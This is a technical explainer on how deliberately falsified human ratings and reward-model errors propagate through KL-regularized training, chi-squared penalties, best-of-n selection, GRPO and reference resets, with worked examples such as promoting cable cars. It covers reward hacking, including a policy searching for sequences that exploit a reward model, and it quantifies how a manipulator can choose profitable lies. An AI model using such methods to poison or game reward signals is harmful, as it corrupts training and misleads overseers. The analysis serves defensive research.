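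If true utility and error are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, expected utility grows without limit as β approaches zero. Without independence, light tails don't guarantee this. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true utility follows a standard normal distribution, and the error has a variance of 4 when utility lies between −1 and 1 but is zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of utility, but the highest rewards come almost entirely from responses with utility between −1 and 1, so selecting for higher rewards cannot push average utility much above one. Independence is a poor assumption for manipulation because a strategic rater's shift depends on what a response recommends.

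### Whether real reward models have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and used Starling to score 16,000 texts generated by Llama-7B-chat. The rewards looked roughly normally distributed, though Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

Samples of this size reveal little about the extreme tail. A set of 16,000 texts would miss a one-in-a-million response 98% of the time, yet at β = 0.05 such a response needs a lead of only 0.69 to make up half the output. The researchers therefore also ran a search that changes tokens to raise Starling's score. The best sequence it found scored about two points above typical Llama output, but its probability under Llama was about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. Producing it in 1% of answers would require a divergence of 13.4 and raise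 the average reward by less than 0.03. By the rarity formula, a two-point lead could make this sequence half of the output only if β were below about 0.002.

The result is reassuring about those two models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and a better search might find higher scores. The result also describes the total reward, of which the error is only one part. Light-tailed rewards suggest that the errors are light-tailed too, but don't prove it.

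A developer can prevent infinite shifts by clipping rewards to a fixed interval. If the interval is one point wide and β = 0.05, the odds of any response can rise by a factor of at most e²⁰, so a response must start with a probability of at least about one in 485 million to reach half of the output. But where true rewards are heavy-tailed, clipping discards real differences between extreme outcomes. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading program, which would have no incentive to pursue gains or avoid losses beyond the cut-off.

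### A chi-squared penalty

Another option is to replace the KL penalty. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, most implementations still used KL as of 2026, and researchers have often dropped other regularizers again in the next generation of a model. The chi-squared penalty is a useful comparison because it makes rarity far more expensive. In the form that Sun and colleagues use, it is

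λ E_ref[(π/π_ref − 1)²].

Let w(y) be the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y). Training then maximizes E_ref[w r − λ(w − 1)²], with w averaging one under the reference policy. Setting the derivative with respect to each w(y) to zero gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) × [1 + (r(y) − E_ref[r])/(2λ)].

This holds as long as no bracket is negative. Where one would be, the optimal policy sets that response's probability to zero and adjusts the others. Rewards now enter linearly, where the KL penalty puts them in an exponential. With equal honest rewards, a shift of δ in a single response changes its probability from p to

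p + p(1 − p)δ/(2λ).

At λ = 0.05, a shift of 0.69 raises the probability of the one-in-a-million response to about eight in a million. Raising it to one half would take a shift of about 50,000 points, because the required shift is now roughly λ/p and no longer depends on the logarithm of p.

To compare the two penalties fairly, we have to match their coefficients. For small changes in the policy, the KL divergence is about half of E_ref[(w − 1)²], so λ = β/2 gives about the same penalty as β. The match for β = 0.05 is λ = 0.025, at which the rare response becomes about fifteen times as likely. The next table compares β = 0.1 with λ = 0.05 for a shift of one point.

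| Probability before the shift | After it, under the KL penalty | After it, under the chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.995% | 100% |
| 1% | 99.6% | 10.9% |
| 0.01% | 69% | 0.11% |
| 0.0001% | 2.2% | 0.0011% |

The chi-squared penalty protects against manipulation only when the favored response is rare. If two answers are equally likely, a reward shift of 0.2 raises the favored one to 88% under the KL penalty and to 100% under the chi-squared penalty. A rater who wants the model to recommend trams for a city would therefore prefer the chi-squared penalty if the model already recommends them half the time.

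Misreporting also usually still benefits the manipulator, because Sun and colleagues' result for the KL penalty extends to every smooth, strongly convex penalty, as long as all responses keep a positive probability. In that case, the manipulator's gain is exactly Cov_ref(u, δ)/(2λ). A manipulator gains by raising the reward of a response they prefer to the reference policy's average answer, so they can work out which lies will help from the reference policy alone, without knowing what the honest raters think.

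Heavy tails matter much less. The increase in average inflation, E_π′[δ] − E_ref[δ], is the covariance of w and δ under the reference policy. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so

E_π′[δ] − E_ref[δ] ≤ √(E_ref[(w − 1)²] × Var_ref(δ)).

The right-hand side is finite whenever δ has a finite variance, as it does with a tail of t⁻³. The first policy in the heavy-tail table has a KL divergence of 0.15, but its E_ref[(w − 1)²] is about 100,000.

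Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, add a KL term to the chi-squared penalty. The KL term keeps every probability above zero, which lets them train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, by changing one line of Rafailov and colleagues' method. They prove that no response can become more than about 1 + R/β times as likely as it was under the reference policy, where R is the range of the rewards and β is the coefficient. Under the KL penalty alone, the factor can be exponential in R/β.

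### Training against heavy-tailed rewards

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that proved the privacy theorem, address the problem by using Rényi divergences in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. These divergences have an order α, and KL is the case α = 1. At order 2, the divergence is the logarithm of one plus E_ref[(w − 1)²]. The paper proves that for orders above one, a fixed divergence keeps the average reward finite even if the tail falls only like exp(−t^θ), with θ between 0 and 1.

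They agree that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they created heavy tails artificially in their first experiment. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with a small reward model and scored the results with a stronger reward model. Before training, they raised the size of each reward to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and kept its sign. The eighth power turns a reward of 2 into 256 and a reward of 3 into 6,561 without changing the ranking of responses. Under the KL penalty, scores from the stronger reward model rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference, while under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10 they usually rose and levelled off.

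All runs used a coefficient of 1. A Rényi divergence of order above one is never smaller than the KL divergence, so the same coefficient regularizes at least as strongly as it would with KL. Some of the stability may therefore come from stronger regularization, which a larger β would also provide.

In a second experiment, the heavy tails arose during training. Zhang and colleagues let a policy search for token sequences that exploit an 8-billion-parameter reward model, which received only the response's tokens, not the prompt. With the KL penalty, the reward kept rising while a separate reward model's scores improved and then fell. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4, the reward and the separate model's scores both tended to rise and then stabilize. Exploitation is easier in this setup than in ordinary training, but the experiment shows that a reward model can produce extreme scores when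 a policy searches for them.

### When the rare response is the good one

A penalty on probability ratios limits good responses as much as manipulated ones. Suppose one answer in a million contains the correct solution to a hard problem, and honest ratings give it a reward 0.69 higher than any other answer. With the KL penalty at β = 0.05, that answer would make up half of the output. With the chi-squared penalty at λ = 0.05, it would make up only eight in a million, and almost all of the possible improvement would be lost. Raising it to one half would require a λ of about 0.0000007. At that value, a reward difference of three millionths of a point between two equally likely answers would be enough to make the model always choose the higher-reward one over the other.

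Huang and colleagues defend this caution on statistical grounds. In their setting, people compare answers drawn from the reference policy, so a response that this policy almost never produces hardly appears in the data, and its fitted reward is little better than a guess. They prove that their method can compete with any policy that the data cover well. The number of comparisons it needs grows in proportion to the average of π/π_ref under the policy it has to match. This average is one million for a policy that always gives the one-in-a-million answer. The best coefficient depends on how well the data cover the policies worth matching, and they leave open how to choose it from the data.

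The defense is weaker when the reward does not come from comparisons. If a program can check a mathematical answer, a correct solution gets a reliable reward however rarely the reference policy produces it, and it becomes an advantage that the KL penalty only weakly discourages rare responses.

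## Best-of-n selection

Best-of-n selection leaves the reference policy unchanged and returns whichever of n draws from it has the highest reward. A response outside those n draws cannot win, however much a manipulator has raised its reward, so best-of-n protects against rare responses far better than the KL penalty does. Among the n draws, however, reward alone determines the winner, so even a tiny shift in reward can change which response wins.

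### The output distribution

Rank all responses to a prompt by reward, and let q now stand for a response's quantile, the probability that a draw from the reference policy has a lower reward. The best of n draws falls below quantile q only if all n draws do, which has probability qⁿ. The rate at which this probability grows with q is n·q^(n−1), so best-of-n gives a response the probability

π_n(y) = n × q(y)^(n−1) × π_ref(y).

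*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) derives this formula for continuous rewards, which is a good approximation when every response is improbable. If a response has a noticeable probability p and covers the quantiles from a to a + p, the exact probability that best-of-n selects it is (a + p)ⁿ − aⁿ. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves this version, assuming that there are finitely many responses and no two have the same reward.

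At n = 16, the top-scoring response becomes 16 times as likely as under the reference policy, while a median response falls to about 0.05% of its reference probability. Responses above roughly the 83rd percentile become more likely, and the rest become less likely. At n = 64, this threshold rises to near the 94th percentile.

The weight q^(n−1) equals exp((n−1) log q), so best-of-n is an exponential tilt of the reference policy with log q in place of the reward and 1/(n−1) in place of β. A reward shift has an effect only by changing q.

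### Distance from the reference policy

The KL divergence of the selected responses from the reference policy is the average of log(n·q^(n−1)) over those responses. Under best-of-n, log q averages −1/n, which gives

KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula log n − (n−1)/n, which many papers treated as the exact KL divergence between the best-of-n policy and the reference policy, is only an upper bound. Suppose there are two possible responses, equally likely under the reference policy. As n grows, the probability of the better one approaches 1 and the divergence approaches log 2, or about 0.69, while the value of the formula keeps rising. The gap is at most 2n(n−1) times the probability of the most likely response, so the formula is accurate when repeated draws almost never produce the same text twice. For a question such as "What is the capital of France?", the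 formula overstates the divergence considerably at n = 20.

The win rate is the probability that a selected response has a higher reward than a fresh draw from the reference policy, with ties counted as half. Each of the n + 1 draws is equally likely to be the best, so the fresh one is the best with probability 1/(n+1). The win rate of best-of-n is therefore n/(n+1), or slightly less if ties are common. With the two equally likely responses, the win rate cannot exceed 75%.

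If rewards under the reference policy follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one, tilting by exp(r/β) shifts the distribution up by 1/β without changing its width, and the KL divergence is 1/(2β²). Setting this equal to the best-of-n formula for KL divergence gives the β that matches a given n.

| n | KL divergence | Win rate | Matching β, in standard deviations of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
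| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 0.89 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% | 0.52 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% | 0.40 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 99.6% | 0.33 |

The matching β falls very slowly because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. A β of 0.2 would take about 730,000 draws per prompt, and 0.1 would take about 10²². If the standard deviation of the reward is around one point, practical values of n therefore keep the output much closer to the reference policy than a typical β of 0.01 to 0.1 does.

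Gui and colleagues show that the win rate of best-of-n is within one percentage point of the highest any policy can achieve at the same KL divergence. They also train a model to imitate the best-of-n distribution, which avoids the need to draw n responses for every prompt. Such a model would reproduce the effects of any manipulation of the reward.

### Only the ranking matters

Best-of-n selection depends only on how the reward model orders the responses. Doubling every reward would act like halving β under a KL penalty, but it doesn't change which response best-of-n selects. A manipulator therefore has to change the order of the responses.

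Shifting a response's score has no effect unless it moves the response past a competitor, and once the response is at the top, a further shift adds nothing. Suppose a response with a probability of 1% starts in the middle of the ranking. At n = 16, best-of-n returns it about five times in a million. If misreporting moves it to the top, best-of-n returns it whenever it appears among the draws. The probability of this is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 15% at n = 16, 47% at n = 64 and 92% at n = 256.

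The probability that best-of-n selection outputs a given response is at most n times that response's probability under the reference policy. At n = 64, a one-in-a-million response can reach at most 64 in a million, even if its reward is infinite. Under the KL penalty with β = 0.05, raising the same response's reward by 0.69 is enough to make it half the output. Because of this bound, heavy-tailed reward errors are also harmless to best-of-n unless they affect responses that the reference policy produces fairly often.

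For smaller shifts, the effect depends on the response's initial reward. The next table shows the effect of raising the reward of a single, very improbable response by half a standard deviation when rewards are normally distributed. It lists the response's probability, as a multiple of its reference probability, under best-of-64 and under the KL-regularized policy at the matching β of 0.40.

| Reward before and after | Best-of-64, before and after | Multiplied by | KL-regularized, before and after | Multiplied by |
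|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 1.5 | 0.0012 to 0.82 | 684 | 0.52 to 1.8 | 3.5 |
| 2.0 to 2.5 | 15 to 43 | 2.9 | 6.5 to 23 | 3.5 |
| 3.0 to 3.5 | 59 to 63 | 1.07 | 80 to 283 | 3.5 |

The factor is the same in every row under the KL penalty, but under best-of-64 it ranges from 684 down to 1.07. In the first row, where the shift is from 1.0 to 1.5, the response is still slightly less likely than under the reference policy, even after its probability is multiplied by 684. With n = 16, the same shift multiplies its probability by only 4.7, from 1.2 to 5.7 times the reference value.

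Under best-of-n, a manipulated response gains probability only from the responses it overtakes, whereas under the KL penalty it gains from all the others. At n = 64, responses with rewards less than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean make up 1.2% of the output, so a manipulator who cannot raise a response above that level can increase its probability by at most 1.2 percentage points.

However, best-of-n has no counterpart to the limit tanh(R/(4β)) on the manipulator's gain, because an arbitrarily small change in reward can be enough to reverse the ranking of two answers. Suppose the reference policy recommends trams and buses equally often, all answers of each kind have the same reward, and the reward for bus answers is 0.001 points higher. With n = 4, the model recommends the tram only if all four draws do, which happens 6% of the time. If a rater raises the reward of tram answers by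 0.002 points, the model recommends the tram 94% of the time. With the KL penalty at β = 0.1, the same change would raise the tram's frequency only from 49.75% to 50.25%.

Real answers with the same recommendation vary in reward because they differ in wording and quality, which makes best-of-n much less sensitive to changes in reward. Suppose the reference model recommends the cable car in 1% of its answers, and the rewards of these answers follow the same normal distribution as those of all other answers. Raising the cable-car rewards by half a standard deviation increases the cable car's share to about 2.9% at n = 64 and to 3.4% under the KL penalty at the matching β. In this case, the two methods are nearly equivalent for a manipulator who wants to promote a recommendation and does not care about the exact text.

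Under best-of-n, a manipulator can at most control which of the n responses is selected, so their expected utility cannot exceed what they would get by picking their favorite each time. This limit rises with n, because a developer who draws more responses to find better answers also gives the manipulator more to choose from.

### Soft best-of-n

*Soft best-of-n* replaces the final choice with a weighted lottery. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) defines it in two steps:

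1. Draw n responses y₁, …, y_n from the reference policy.
2. Return response y_i with probability exp(r(y_i)/β) / Σ exp(r(y_j)/β), where the sum runs over the n draws.

The paper writes λ for β. As β approaches zero, the lottery always selects the draw with the highest reward, so the method becomes ordinary best-of-n. If β is very large, all n draws have the same chance of being selected, which is equivalent to drawing once from the reference policy.

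With β fixed and n growing, the output approaches the exponentially tilted policy that KL-regularized training aims for. The paper proves that for rewards between 0 and 1, the KL divergence of the tilted policy from soft best-of-n is at most

sinh²(1/(2β))/n,

where sinh is the hyperbolic sine, (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/2. The 1/n rate cannot be improved in general, but the other factor explodes as β falls. To guarantee a divergence of 0.01, the bound requires 28 draws at β = 1, about 3,700 at β = 0.2 and about 550,000 at β = 0.1. The reason is that at a low β the tilted policy can favor responses that only a huge sample would contain.

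This slow convergence is an advantage when the reward is manipulated. Soft best-of-n still caps a response's probability at n times its reference probability, and it also restores the limit that depends on β, tanh(R/(4β)). Once the n responses are drawn, soft best-of-n selects among them according to the KL-optimal policy for a reference policy that gives each draw a probability of 1/n. The limit holds for any reference policy, so it holds for every possible set of draws and therefore for the average over them.

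The next table uses the cable car example again, with equal honest rewards and a shift of half a point. Ties are broken at random, so the cable car's honest share is 1% under every method.

| n | Best-of-n | Soft best-of-n, β = 0.1 | Soft best-of-n, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.9% | 13.5% | 1.6% |
| 64 | 47.4% | 35.1% | 1.6% |
| 256 | 92.4% | 53.4% | 1.6% |
| No limit | 100% | 60.0% | 1.6% |

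The last row for soft best-of-n is the tilted policy. Soft selection makes more difference as n grows. At β = 1, it removes nearly all of the manipulation's effect at every n. At β = 0.1 and n = 16, it barely reduces the effect, because a cable-car answer that appears among the draws is still chosen about 91% of the time.

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) bounds the regret of ordinary and soft best-of-n when the reward model is wrong. Regret is the shortfall in true reward compared with always giving the best response. For ordinary best-of-n, the bound grows with the largest error that the reward model makes on any response. For soft best-of-n, it depends instead on an average of the squared errors that gives extra weight to large ones, though less so as β rises. The soft best-of-n bound also includes a term β log(1/p*), where p* is the reference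 probability of the truly best responses, because the method does not always take the highest reward. When the reward model has errors, an intermediate β can give soft best-of-n a lower bound than ordinary best-of-n.

These bounds are too loose to be informative about a rare manipulated response. Both multiply the error by 1/√p, where p is the reference probability of the responses with the highest fitted reward. If misreporting gives the highest fitted reward only to a worthless one-in-a-million response, that factor is 1,000, and on a reward scale from 0 to 1 both bounds exceed the largest possible regret. But best-of-64 would return that response at most 64 times in a million. A lower upper bound for the soft method also doesn't prove that its actual regret is lower.

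The paper's experiment supports smoothing more directly. The researchers used OLMo-2 1B, a small open language model, to generate answers to prompts from a safety test set. They selected answers with either a strong reward model of 8 billion parameters or a weaker one of 7 billion, and used another language model to judge true quality. With the weaker reward model, ordinary best-of-n got worse at large n, and smoothing reduced the decline. The reward errors were accidental, so the experiment does not show how smoothing performs against errors planted deliberately.

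### Choosing n with a trusted judge

If too large an n gives reward errors too much influence, the developer can look for the n at which true quality peaks. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) call this hedging in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, uses a sample of responses that have both reward model scores and trusted scores. It converts the reward model scores into quantiles and finds the n at which the average trusted score stops rising. For soft best-of-n, it keeps n fixed and adjusts β until trusted score and quantile have zero covariance among the selected responses.

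A simple example shows what hedging does to a manipulation. Suppose the true value of a response equals its quantile, except that misreporting has put worthless responses with a total probability of 1% at the top. The expected true value under best-of-n is then

n/(n+1) × 0.99^(n+1).

The expected true reward peaks at 0.81 for n = 9 and n = 10, then falls to 0.51 at n = 64. Choosing n = 10 instead of n = 64 cuts the manipulated share of the output from 47% to just under 10%, which is still about ten times the share under the reference policy. More generally, if the manipulated responses have a small total probability p under the reference policy, the best n is about 1/√p, and their share of the output is then about √p.

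The protection can vanish if the developer chooses a single n for all prompts. Suppose the manipulation affects only one prompt in a hundred, such as those about transport. In this example, the average true value over all prompts rises without limit as n grows, because better answers to the other 99 outweigh the damage. HedgeTune would therefore not cap n, and at a large n the manipulated answer would be selected for nearly every transport prompt. Calibrating each topic separately would reveal the problem, but it requires trusted scores for each topic. If these scores come from a judge trained on the same falsified comparisons, the manipulation will look like an improvement.

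Khalaf and colleagues state that for any bounded, non-negative true reward, the average either moves in one direction as n grows or has a single turning point. This is false without a further condition on how true reward varies with rank. Suppose that, when ranked by the reward model, responses are worth 1 between the 30th and 90th percentiles and above the 99th, and 0 elsewhere. The average true reward is 0.61 at n = 1, 0.74 at n = 2, 0.30 at n = 30 and almost 1 at n = 1,000, so it has two turning points. A manipulator could produce this pattern by raising the scores of bad responses to just below those of the best ones. A search for a single peak would then stop at n = 2 or return the low point.

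Khalaf and colleagues built a reward model whose errors resemble a manipulation of the top ranks. They generated 60,000 summaries of a single post and set the proxy reward equal to the true reward for all but the top-scoring responses. Among those, a higher proxy reward meant a lower true reward. Even when only the top 5% had such errors, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen β achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. The researchers knew every response's true reward, which a developer facing a strategic rater usually does not.

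They also introduce *best-of-Poisson*, which sets n to one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, then applies best-of-n. When rewards are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is within 0.007 of that of the tilted policy with the same average reward. The method makes the strength of selection easier to tune, but gives almost no extra protection against a manipulated reward. If the response with the highest reward makes up 1% of samples, it makes up 47.3% of the output under best-of-Poisson with an average of 64 draws, compared with 47.4% under best-of-64.

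### Chi-squared selection

Changing the selection rule so that it tolerates errors in the top ranks is more effective. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) apply the chi-squared penalty from training to selection. They first explain why ordinary best-of-n can fail at large n. Their bound on the regret contains the term √(n·ε²), where ε² is the reward model's mean squared error over the reference policy's responses, and they construct cases in which the regret grows at this rate.

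A manipulator can cause such a case by concentrating the error on rare responses. Suppose ε is 0.05, which makes the reward model look accurate on average. The same mean squared error allows a shift of 0.4 on responses with a total probability of 1/64, if there is no error on the rest. If the shift gives these responses the highest scores, best-of-64 returns one of them about 63% of the time. A larger n would allow a larger shift on a rarer group. A reward model's average error is therefore a poor guide to how reliable it will be under best-of-n.

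Their remedy, InferenceTimePessimism, is meant to produce the same policy as training with the chi-squared penalty, in which a response's weight rises linearly with its reward. The developer draws n responses to estimate the constant that makes the weights average one, then goes through a set of draws, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and outputs the first one accepted. If none is accepted, the method returns one extra draw from the reference policy.

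In the cable-car example, with the chi-squared coefficient matched to β = 0.1, a half-point shift in reward raises the cable car's share from 1% to 6%, compared with 60% under the KL penalty and 47% under best-of-64. Sampling the chi-squared-regularized policy takes about six draws on average before one is accepted, while sampling the KL-regularized policy the same way would take about 60. Drawing more responses makes the output follow the intended weights more closely but does not give the manipulated reward more influence. In best-of-n, by contrast, n sets both the computing budget and the strength of selection.

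As in training, the chi-squared penalty is no defense when the favored answer is already common.

Huang and colleagues compared their method with best-of-n on mathematics and chemistry questions, drawing up to 8,192 responses per question. With Phi-3-Mini as the reference model and the smallest of four reward models, best-of-n lowered accuracy on elementary mathematics problems by 5.6% relative to the reference model, while their method left it about unchanged. With the largest reward model, best-of-n improved accuracy by 13.1% and their method by 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant, even though the researchers reported their method's results with the best β for each case. They suspect that best-of-n does well here because answers are either right or wrong, and they expect a larger difference on tasks where answers vary more finely in quality.

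Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that expected true reward is often not meaningful in practice and judge methods by win rate instead. They prove that earlier alternatives to best-of-n are suboptimal by that measure. Ordinary best-of-n is still open to reward hacking, so they propose a variant that provably eliminates it while still achieving the best possible performance.

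### Caps, ensembles and caution

A cap on the reward is a simpler way to limit the influence of the top ranks. Best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards, so a cap works by creating ties. Suppose the cap gives the top 10% of responses the same reward, and the developer breaks ties at random. The tied responses include a manipulated one that the model produces 1% of the time. At n = 64, the manipulated response then makes up 10% of the output instead of 47%. But the developer can no longer tell good answers from excellent ones within the top 10%.

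Beirami and colleagues analyze a method with the same effect, which they call *rewind-and-repeat*. The developer draws responses until one reaches a set reward threshold. If a tenth of draws reach it, the win rate is 95%, the KL divergence is 2.3, and the manipulated response again makes up 10% of the output. Best-of-19 has the same win rate and a smaller KL divergence of 2.0, but returns the manipulated response 17% of the time, so a smaller divergence does not guarantee better protection against a particular manipulation.

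*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) tests reward caps in ARGS, a related method that uses a reward model to guide the choice of each token. At a β of 2, the output showed no reward hacking even without a cap. At a smaller β without a cap, rewards rose while the share of answers that GPT-4 judged at least as good as a comparison answer fell below 40%. A tight cap on the reward per token prevented this. Such a cap reduces the range R of a manipulator's shift, but a shift within the cap keeps its full effect.

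Combining several reward models can also reduce the effect of manipulation. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) combine generative reward models in a logarithmic opinion pool, which raises each model's probabilities to a chosen power, called its weight, and multiplies the results. They calibrate the weights to reduce reward hacking, and report that this makes selection more robust while preserving performance. If only one of the models was trained on a rater's false comparisons, giving that model a small weight shrinks the resulting shift in proportion. If all the models were trained on the same comparisons, they share the shift and combining them does not remove it.

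*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers reward estimates for responses that look unlike familiar ones. This suits errors that arise when best-of-n selects unusual text that the reward model scores unreliably. But a rater who falsifies comparisons to promote cable cars raises the reward of ordinary, well-written answers, and a penalty on unusual responses is unlikely to lower their scores.

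## What happens in actual training

The formulas for a manipulator's gain assume that training reaches the optimum for a known β. In practice, the configured β only partly determines how far a reward shift moves the model. Reward rescaling, the length of training and updates to the reference policy can make the model behave as if β had a value several times larger or smaller, called the effective coefficient.

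A developer can estimate it from the trained model. At the optimum, log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] equals r(y)/β plus a constant, so for two answers to the same prompt

effective coefficient = difference in reward / difference in log(π/π_ref).

Suppose one answer's reward is a point higher than another's, and training has multiplied the odds of the first over the second by 20. The effective coefficient is 1/ln 20, or 0.33, even if the configuration file sets β to 0.05. If different pairs of answers give very different values, no single coefficient describes the policy.

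### Reward normalization

Dividing all rewards by their standard deviation s replaces exp(r/β) with exp(r/(βs)), so the effective coefficient in the original units is β × s. At β = 0.1, a half-point increase in a response's original reward multiplies its odds by 148 without normalization. With normalization, the factor is 12.2 if s is 2 and about 22,000 if s is 0.5.

Dividing the reward changes its balance with the KL penalty if the developer does it before adding the penalty, but not after. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares its implementation of PPO with four others. Three of the five normalize the rewards, and all five rescale the advantages, which measure how much better an output turned out than expected. In the paper's implementation, the advantage already includes the penalty, so rescaling divides reward and penalty by the same number and leaves their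 balance at β.

Ivison and colleagues do not normalize rewards, and they report that their runs were quite robust to large differences in reward models' output ranges. This conflicts with the formula, under which doubling the range should act like halving β. One possible explanation is that rescaled advantages keep the size of each update roughly constant, so a run that ends before the optimum moves about equally far whatever the range. The policy could also have changed in ways that benchmark scores did not capture.

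For each prompt, group relative policy optimization (GRPO) draws a group of answers, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by their standard deviation. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) proves that as the groups grow, each round of an unclipped version of GRPO produces a policy proportional to π_ref × exp(standardized reward/β). The effective KL coefficient is therefore β times the standard deviation of rewards under the policy before the update, so it differs between prompts and changes during training.

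| Standard deviation of the rewards for a prompt | Effective coefficient at β = 0.1 | Odds multiplied by, for a shift of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 7.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 22,026 |

A lie has the most effect on prompts where honest rewards barely differ. If they don't differ at all, the standard deviation comes entirely from the lie, so the size of the lie cancels out when rewards are standardized. For example, if eight answers have equal honest rewards and the lie shifts only the reward of the one that recommends the cable car, that answer's standardized reward is about 2.6 whether the shift is half a point or a thousandth of a point. But if the model recommends the cable car in 1% of its answers, 92% of groups of eight contain no cable-car answer, and the model learns nothing about recommending it from those groups.

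If answers are scored only as right or wrong and a share p of them is right, s is √(p(1−p)), which is 0.5 when half are right and 0.1 when 1% or 99% are. *f-GRPO and Beyond* keeps the penalty outside the normalization, so the effective coefficient would be β/2 on a prompt where half the answers are right and β/10 on one where 1% or 99% are. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) analyzes subtracting the penalty from the reward before normalizing. It finds that the penalty's weight is then scaled by 1/√(p(1−p)), which varies across prompts and over training, and treats this as a flaw. But this version is less useful to a manipulator on a single prompt, because the reward is scaled by the same factor and the balance between reward and penalty stays at β.

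*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) describes the division as an adaptive step size, with the algorithm taking larger steps on prompts where rewards vary little. This interpretation fits best when the developer uses no KL penalty or normalizes the penalty along with the reward, because normalization then changes how fast the policy moves on a prompt but not which policy is optimal for it.

The product β × s also relies on the usual KL penalty. According to *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025), GRPO's own penalty essentially amounts, once the policy has settled, to the divergence with the two policies exchanged, KL(π_ref ‖ π). Maximizing the average standardized reward A under that penalty gives

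π(y) = π_ref(y) × β/(c − A(y)),

where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to one. For values of A that are small compared with β, this is nearly the same as the exponential formula. For larger values it differs in a way that favors rare responses. If one very rare response has a standardized reward of 1 and all others have 0, its optimal share at β = 0.1 is about 90%, almost regardless of how rare it was. The exchanged divergence charges for taking probability away from common responses and hardly charges at all for giving it to rare ones. What protects against a rare response here is that training may never sample it.

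### Training that stops short of the optimum

An idealized version of policy training shows what early stopping does. Suppose that each step adds

η × (r(y) − β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)])

to the log-probability of every response and then rescales the probabilities. The step size is η, and training starts from the reference policy. After t steps the policy is an exponential tilt of the reference policy with

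effective coefficient = β / [1 − (1 − ηβ)^t].

The coefficient starts very large and falls towards β. The next table shows the cable car, which starts at 1% and has a half-point shift, with η = 0.1.

| Steps | Effective coefficient, β = 0.1 | Cable car | Effective coefficient, β = 0.05 | Cable car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.55 | 2.4% | 0.52 | 2.6% |
| 100 | 0.16 | 19% | 0.13 | 34% |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 60% | 0.05 | 99.5% |

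After 20 steps, halving β has made almost no difference, because the policy is still so close to the reference policy that the penalty barely affects it. The effective coefficient is roughly 1/(ηt) for either β. A developer who tests two values of β in short runs could wrongly conclude that β doesn't affect manipulation.

The same calculation covers training without a KL term, which some developers choose when a program can check the answers. With β = 0, the effective coefficient is exactly 1/(ηt), which keeps falling throughout training but never reaches zero in a finite run. With η = 0.1, a hundred steps without a penalty would bring the cable car's share to 60%, the same as a completed run at β = 0.1.

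Real training adjusts the weights of a neural network, so it cannot change each response's log-probability independently, and the numbers in the table are only a guide. Real training also uses a limited sample of responses. In their main PPO runs, Ivison and colleagues drew one answer for each of about 61,000 prompts and went through the prompts once. If a manipulated response has a probability of one in a million on every prompt, such a run has a 94% chance of never producing it. The run would therefore probably never reward this response, even if a shift made it half of the optimal policy's output.

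A recommendation that makes up 1% of answers is easier for training to reach. If 600 of the prompts concern transport, about six of the sampled answers will recommend the cable car, and rewarding them will raise the probability of similar answers. As similar answers become more likely, training can also reach a text that was too rare to sample at first. Limited sampling delays the rise in that text's probability but doesn't impose the kind of upper limit that best-of-n does.

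### Resetting the reference policy

Some developers train in rounds and use the model from one round as the reference policy for the next. Each round then multiplies the odds of a manipulated response by exp(δ/β) again. After T rounds with the same shift, the policy is

π_T(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(T r(y)/β),

where π_ref is the original reference policy, so the effective coefficient is β/T.

With δ = 0.1 and β = 0.2, one round multiplies the odds by 1.65 and four rounds by 7.4. The cable car's share rises from 1% to 1.6% after one round and 6.9% after four. If the developer keeps the original reference policy, the multiplier stays at 1.65 however many rounds follow, because the optimum doesn't change.

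Resets also preserve a manipulation after the false ratings are removed. Suppose those ratings affect only the first of four rounds. With a fixed reference policy, training on clean rewards leads back to the honest policy. With resets, the second round starts from a reference policy already altered by the false ratings, and under the formula the multiplier of 1.65 persists through the last round. Honest differences in reward compound in the same way, so if honest raters prefer another answer by more than the shift, resets can make the manipulated answer very unlikely.

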